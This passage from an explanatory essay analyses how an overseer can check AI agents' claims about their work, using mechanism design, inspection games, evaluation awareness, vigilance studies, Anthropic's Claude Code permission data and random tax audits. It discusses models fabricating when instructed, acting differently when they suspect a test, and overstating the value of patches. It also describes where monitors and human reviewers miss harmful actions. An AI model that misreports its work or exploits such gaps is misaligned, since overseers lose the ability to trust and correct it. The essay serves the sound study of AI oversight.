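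Models can also respond to an incentive but misjudge it. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), language models act as merchants who lose reputation when customers complain. Because some complaints are mistaken, the system doesn't penalize a low rate of them. One model was told to exploit this by making up just enough to stay within the tolerated range. Its fabrication rate was 47% to 77%, far too high to stay within that range, and its reputation collapsed.

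A perfectly calculating merchant would have avoided the penalty and done far less harm to customers. So an overseer can't assume that the theory's strategic liar is the worst case for customers, although a clumsy liar is easier to catch. The experiment also doesn't show that the model would have tried to exploit the rule without being instructed to.

### Whether models notice that someone is testing them

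To foresee a check, a model needs some idea of when one is likely. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it may be in a test. This awareness is evidence for part of the foresight the theorem requires, but a model may suspect a test without connecting it to any penalty.

*Deviant Machines* finds no sign in the incidents it examines that the agents anticipated a sanction. The evidence that they noticed they were being observed is stronger. In 12 of 20 runs, Google's Gemini raised the possibility of a test in its written reasoning. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down, or mention the possibility and then disregard it.

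Anthropic's Mythos 5 was more candid when told that nobody was observing it. It seems to have responded to observation, but in the opposite direction from deterrence, which should make an agent more honest when it expects scrutiny. The paper calls the direction of such effects ambiguous.

Evaluation awareness can make the engineer's measurements misleading. Suppose a model misreports the value of its patches 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 60% of her trials, she will measure a rate of 4.6%. If it suspects one in only 5% of its ordinary work, the rate there will be about 9.6%, roughly twice what she measured.

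If the model also thought a check was possible during ordinary work, it would misreport 1% of the time both in tests and in use, and the measured rate would be accurate. The problem in this example is that the model can tell tests from ordinary work. An engineer who wants to deter misreporting should therefore make her tests look like ordinary tasks, which also makes the results more reliable.

### Checks without deterrence

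The weak responses in these experiments may mean that the prospect of a check doesn't deter the models. If so, the theorem doesn't explain why harmful patches come with honest claims. But the models may also have no motive to misreport. Su's models could have falsely claimed success and almost never did, even without a penalty for lying.

If the engineer knew that the strong model always reported honestly, she could merge every patch with a claim of 8 or 4 without reading it and use the default for the rest. The team would save 5 hours per bug, compared with 4 under the selective rule. The reviews that keep a strategic model honest would take time and bring no benefit.

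Even an honest model makes mistakes. Suppose it sincerely claims 8 for one in ten of its harmful patches and reports all the others correctly. Merging claims of 8 and 4 unread then saves 4.7 hours per bug, and reviewing the claims of 8 would reduce the saving to 4.3 hours. Only about 9% of those claims are wrong, so the nine-hour setbacks that reviews prevent don't make up for the two hours each review takes. Reviews become worthwhile if a harmful patch sets the team back more than 22 hours, or if the model makes this mistake with more than 29% of its harmful patches.

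The engineer is then deciding where to look for errors, and her reviews don't have to act as a threat to be useful. Her choice should depend on how often each kind of output is wrong, how much harm the errors do and what a review can find. A claim of 4 may be worth reviewing before a claim of 8 if the model's claims are less accurate for modest patches.

She can't safely assume that a model will stay honest because it was honest last month. If she merges claims unread and the developer later uses merges as a training reward, the model may learn to exaggerate. She therefore has to choose between the two readings again for each new version, using evidence from the kind of work the model does.

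The engineer could get such evidence by varying the rule. She could truthfully announce that she will review 10% of strong claims on some tasks and 90% on others, then compare how often harmful patches arrive with strong claims. A difference would suggest that the model anticipates review. To reliably detect a fall in false claims from 10% to 5%, she would have to examine about 430 harmful patches under each announcement. If she found no difference, the model might be honest or insensitive to the rule, and she could tell which from the rate of false claims.

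## Whether the overseer keeps checking, and what random checks add

The engineer's announcement that she will review 90% of strong claims can affect the model only if she keeps reviewing them. The theorem assumes that she does, even though every review looks wasted when the rule works.

### Three things to commit to

Erlanson and Kleiner find that their voting rule depends on the overseer's commitment to keep making costly checks that never find a lie, to stand by decisions that look wrong at the time, and to penalize anyone she catches lying.

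The executive's investment shows why the decisions can look wrong. Suppose sales would gain 9 million and production would lose 8.5 million. After subtracting the costs of checking, the weights are 8.2 in favor and 8.3 against. Production's claim is decisive, so the executive checks it and finds it true. She now has good reason to believe the investment would add half a million to her payoff, but the rule requires her to turn it down.

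The rule makes sense before she has checked anyone. If she invested, the claim from sales would be decisive, and checking it costs 0.6 million more than checking production, which is more than the investment is worth. Once she has checked production, however, she can avoid the extra cost by believing the head of sales. If she does this regularly, he will start claiming 9 million when his gain is 3 million.

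Penalizing liars is much less demanding. If checks are perfect, the executive only has to make the decision she would have made if the liar had told the truth, so she never has to threaten anything harsh.

Even this takes some discipline, because the engineer has to reject overstated patches that she knows beat the default. Suppose the strong model claims 8 hours for a patch worth 4. After the review, she knows that the patch beats the default by an hour, and she has already spent two hours checking it. If she merges such patches, the model gains by claiming 8 for all of them. She then reviews two-thirds of the patches instead of one-third, and the team saves 3.7 hours per bug instead of 4.

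### When proof costs nothing to read

In some models, the overseer doesn't need to commit to a rule in advance. In *Mechanisms with Evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) study an overseer who can't investigate agents, but the agents may have documents that prove facts about their types, which she can read for free. In a broad class of these problems, she does just as well by making the best decision after seeing the evidence as by committing to the best possible rule.

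Suppose that half of the time, regardless of the patch's value, the strong model can prove what its patch is worth, and that confirming a proof takes the engineer no time. The model will attach the proofs it has for patches worth 8 or 4 and withhold those for harmful ones. The patches without a proof are half of those worth 8, half of those worth 4 and all of the harmful ones, so their average value is zero. The engineer merges the patches with proofs and otherwise uses the default. This saves 4 hours per bug, and she would want to make each of these decisions anyway.

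The engineer couldn't do better than this by making a promise. She would like to identify the good patches that lack a proof, but a promise can't supply the missing proofs. She would also like the model to reveal which patches are harmful, but she would have to reward it for doing so by merging some of them. She wants to identify harmful patches so that she can avoid merging them.

*Mechanisms with Evidence* shows how to calculate the favored-agent rule for costly verification by turning it into a problem with free evidence. In the patch example, we subtract the two-hour review time from each patch's value and treat the harmful patch as the only one without a proof. We then add the review time divided by the harmful patch's probability, 2 ÷ 1/3 = 6 hours, to the harmful patch's value. Its adjusted value is −6 − 2 + 6 = −2, which is the same threshold for the strong model as before.

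But the bonus represents the reviews the engineer saves by promising the worst patches a better chance, not any merit in the patch itself. An engineer who hasn't made that promise has no reason to count the bonus. The paper therefore warns that its result about commitment may not hold when checks are costly. Erlanson and Kleiner give a related reason: an overseer distorts her decisions to save on costly checks, and she has no reason to do so when evidence is free.

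An engineer who doubts that she will keep checking should therefore prefer work that comes with proof she can check quickly. For example, a test that fails without the patch and passes with it takes seconds to run, although it proves nothing about behavior it doesn't cover.

### An inspection game

Economists use inspection games to study overseers who can't commit to a checking policy. For each output, the agent decides whether to misbehave and the overseer decides whether to check, without knowing each other's choice. Suppose a check always detects misbehavior, and the overseer loses 1 for each check and 50 for each bad output she doesn't check. The agent gains 1 if it misbehaves unnoticed and loses 4 if she catches it.

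If the agent always behaved well, the overseer would stop checking, and the agent would then gain by misbehaving. If it always misbehaved, she would check everything, so it would do better to behave. In equilibrium, both therefore randomize. The overseer randomizes only if checking and skipping leave her equally well off on average. This requires 50 times the share of bad outputs to equal 1, so 2% of outputs are bad. The agent randomizes only if she checks 20% of outputs.

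The overseer loses 1 per output on average, as much as if she checked everything. If she could commit to checking slightly more than 20% of outputs, the agent would never misbehave and she would lose about 0.2 per output. The table shows how the result depends on the numbers.

| Change | Bad outputs without commitment | Outputs she checks | Loss per output without commitment | Loss per output with commitment |
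|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Agent loses 9 if caught | 2% | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| A check costs 0.1 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| A bad output costs 500 | 0.2% | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Checks catch 80% | 2.5% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.25 |

A harsher penalty doesn't reduce misbehavior, because the overseer responds by checking less, and the share of bad outputs stays at 2%. The fines in the earlier examples worked better because the overseer had committed to a rate of checking.

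A language model may not calculate like this agent, but the engineer can still stop checking for the same reason. If she checks 149 outputs and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% are bad, so further checks no longer seem worthwhile. But if the developer has been using her checks to train the model, they may be the reason the rate is low. If she stopped, she would learn this only after the rate had risen again.

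### How well people look for rare problems

An engineer who keeps checking may still become less careful. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Later experiments confirmed the effect and helped explain it. Wolfe and other colleagues found in 2007 that people who rarely see a target become more inclined to answer that nothing is there, though they don't get worse at telling targets from other objects. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and feedback counteracted this tendency. In the same year, Fleck and Mitroff found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their last answer, so some of the misses were probably hasty responses.

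Experts also miss more when the things they are looking for are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, but only 12% when the same images appeared in a test where half of the cases had cancer. Code review takes longer than looking at an image and allows a reviewer to go back, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

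Anthropic has more direct evidence about AI agents. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. They do reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but someone may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

The planted commands in Anthropic's permission study are a better test, because every one of them was dangerous. Testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of the difference may come from which testers reach 50 requests, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

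Such lapses also weaken the case for checking at all. In the inspection game, a check that catches 17% of bad outputs is worth doing only if at least 12% of outputs are bad. If it catches 5%, at least 40% have to be bad. Many users seem to have decided that permission requests aren't worth their time. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned them off or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them turned off.

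One remedy is to plant faults. If one patch in a hundred is harmful, adding ten faulty patches to every hundred real ones makes one patch in ten faulty. The engineer's workload rises by a tenth, and she learns how many faults she misses. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, and someone has to make sure the team never ships them.

### What automated review fixes

Fatigue doesn't affect a program, and in Anthropic's study the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session was. A program also keeps checking after a thousand checks that found nothing, which solves much of the commitment problem. It takes few resources to run, and in the inspection game, checks that take fewer resources reduce misbehavior even without commitment.

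Claude Code's auto mode can hold users to checks that they might otherwise skip. The mode sets aside any permission so broad that dangerous commands could bypass the classifier, even if the user granted it earlier. The classifier is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even at the user's request. But users can still switch to another mode, so they aren't fully committed to these checks.

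Adding a person to the classifier would have helped very little in the permission study. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Together they would have caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers were even less likely than usual to notice the 116 commands that the classifier missed, since they would have caught about 16 of them, instead of six, if their misses had been independent of the classifier's.

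Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the permission study, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used each mode for different work. Another limitation is that a model did the grading.

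Automation doesn't help with problems the program can't recognize. A tired engineer may notice tomorrow what she missed today, but a classifier with a blind spot will probably miss the same thing every time. So someone has to keep testing the classifier, and that person will also see long runs of clean results.

Automation can also move human work elsewhere. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies that adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests, and describes teams whose agents work overnight so that engineers can review finished pull requests in the morning. He and colleagues found that human review of pull requests was already declining. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

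### Random checks as a deterrent

So far, the overseer has checked claims that could change her decision or outputs that look suspicious. She could also check a random sample of the outputs that her rule would let through. Under the original theorem, these extra checks would be wasted, because the unchecked default already gives agents no reason to lie.

Random checks make more sense if the two sides can pay each other. Border and Sobel (1987) and Mookherjee and Png (1989) studied audits of a single agent under this assumption, as Ben-Porath and colleagues note. Both found that the best audits are random. As with fines, the chance of an audit can deter lying if a liar stands to lose enough. In both models, the auditor also rewards people if an audit shows they were honest.

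Suppose people with high incomes owe 40 in tax and people with low incomes owe 10. Someone with a high income who claims a low one pays 10 if nobody audits him and 60 if an audit exposes him. To make him indifferent between lying and paying the 40, the tax office has to audit 60% of the people who claim a low income.

Now suppose that people who claim a low income pay 16, or only 5 if an audit confirms their claim. Honest people still pay 10 on average. A liar pays 16 if he escapes an audit and can never get the discount, so the office needs to audit only 55% of low claims.

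Random checks can be useful without payments if the overseer decides how much an agent gets. Erlanson and Kleiner consider a single agent who always wants more of something. Suppose a model asks for computing time, and the weakest claim gets 2 hours while a stronger one gets 8. If a check exposes a lie, the model gets nothing. The overseer has to check the stronger claim with probability 1 − 2/8, or 75%, so that making it falsely yields 2 hours on average, the same as the weakest claim. For a claim that gets 4 hours, 50% is enough. The best rule always gives the weakest claim something, which the overseer can take away from a liar.

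Imperfect checks are another reason to check at random. If a check can err, the overseer has to check some claims that aren't decisive, and one way to choose them is by lottery.

In all of these cases, checking a liar takes away something he would otherwise have had. If a random check catches a harmful patch that the flag rule missed, the model loses only the merge. With a monitor that misses 10% of harmful patches, randomly reviewing 5% of unflagged patches reduces a harmful patch's chance of getting through from 10% to 9.5%, which is unlikely to deter a model that cares only about merging.

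### Random checks as a measurement

Random checks are more useful for finding what the rule misses. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, including 20 bad ones that the rule would let through. If the engineer reviews a random 5% of the outputs and recognizes every bad one she sees, her chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| Share she reviews | Number of reviews | Chance of finding at least one of 20 | Chance of finding at least one of 2 |
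|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 18% | 2% |
| 5% | 500 | 64% | 10% |
| 14% | 1,400 | 95% | 26% |
| 50% | 5,000 | almost 100% | 75% |

So a small sample will usually reveal when a rule misses many bad outputs, but it is unlikely to catch the last few. It also gives only a rough estimate of how many the rule misses. If she finds exactly one bad output in her 500 reviews, her best estimate is 20 among the 10,000, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 110.

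If the overseer finds no failures, she can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. After 300 clean random checks, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 clean results only about 5% of the time. The 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean checks, so she would need about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

A clean check therefore still helps measure the failure rate, because it lowers the upper limit on what that rate could be. This gives the engineer a reason to keep checking even if no check ever finds a failure. But the benefit shrinks as checks accumulate, since the first 300 clean checks lower the limit to 1% and the next 300 lower it only to 0.5%.

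The calculation also assumes that she would recognize a bad output. If she notices 80% of them, 300 clean checks only show that the rate is below about 1.25%. If she notices 5%, as the testers did late in their sessions, the same checks only show that it is below about 20%.

The sample has to be random too. If the overseer picks whatever looks interesting or is quick to read, the result applies only to outputs of that kind. It is safer to have a program choose the sample before anyone sees the outputs. When the developer releases a new version of the model, or users start giving it different work, she has to start counting again.

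### A failure that happens only once

Sampling works best for problems that recur. With a 5% sample, about 19 bad outputs get through for every one the engineer catches. That may be acceptable if each one wastes a few hours and she can fix the cause once she has found an example. But if the first bad output does irreversible damage, catching a later one doesn't help.

Suppose one output in 100,000 destroys data that would take a million hours to recreate. The average loss is then 10 hours per output, so a reliable two-hour review of every output would be worthwhile. Yet 300 random checks would all come back clean 99.7% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the overseer would need about 300,000 clean checks. If exactly one of the next 10,000 outputs is destructive, a random 5% sample has a 5% chance of catching it.

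The engineer needs either to check every output that could do such damage or to make the damage impossible. People are bad at noticing rare problems, so the second option is probably more reliable. She could keep backups that the model can't reach, or withhold permission to delete data.

### Random audits of Danish taxpayers

Tax authorities face a similar problem because they usually audit the returns that look suspicious, which tells them little about evasion in the rest. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment with random audits on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the other half. The following year, it randomly chose people in both groups and sent them letters threatening an audit.

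The random audits revealed where people cheated. According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, people evaded tax on only 0.3% of the income that third parties such as employers had reported, but on 37% of the income that no third party had reported. Since third parties reported 95% of all income, these figures imply that overall evasion was about 2%, and that nearly nine tenths of it came from the remaining 5%. Auditors can't find all hidden income, so the true rates were probably higher.

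*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the low overall rate of tax evasion more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. An engineer could use random checks similarly, for example to compare what a model reports about its own work with what independent logs confirm. If nearly all the errors were in the model's own reports, she would know where to add checks.

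Kleven and colleagues also found that people reported more of their income after receiving a letter threatening an audit, and that the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability. People who had been audited the year before also reported more, which suggests that the audit had made them think they were more likely to get caught. A language model that starts each task without memory of earlier ones can't learn from an audit in this way unless the developer uses the result in training.
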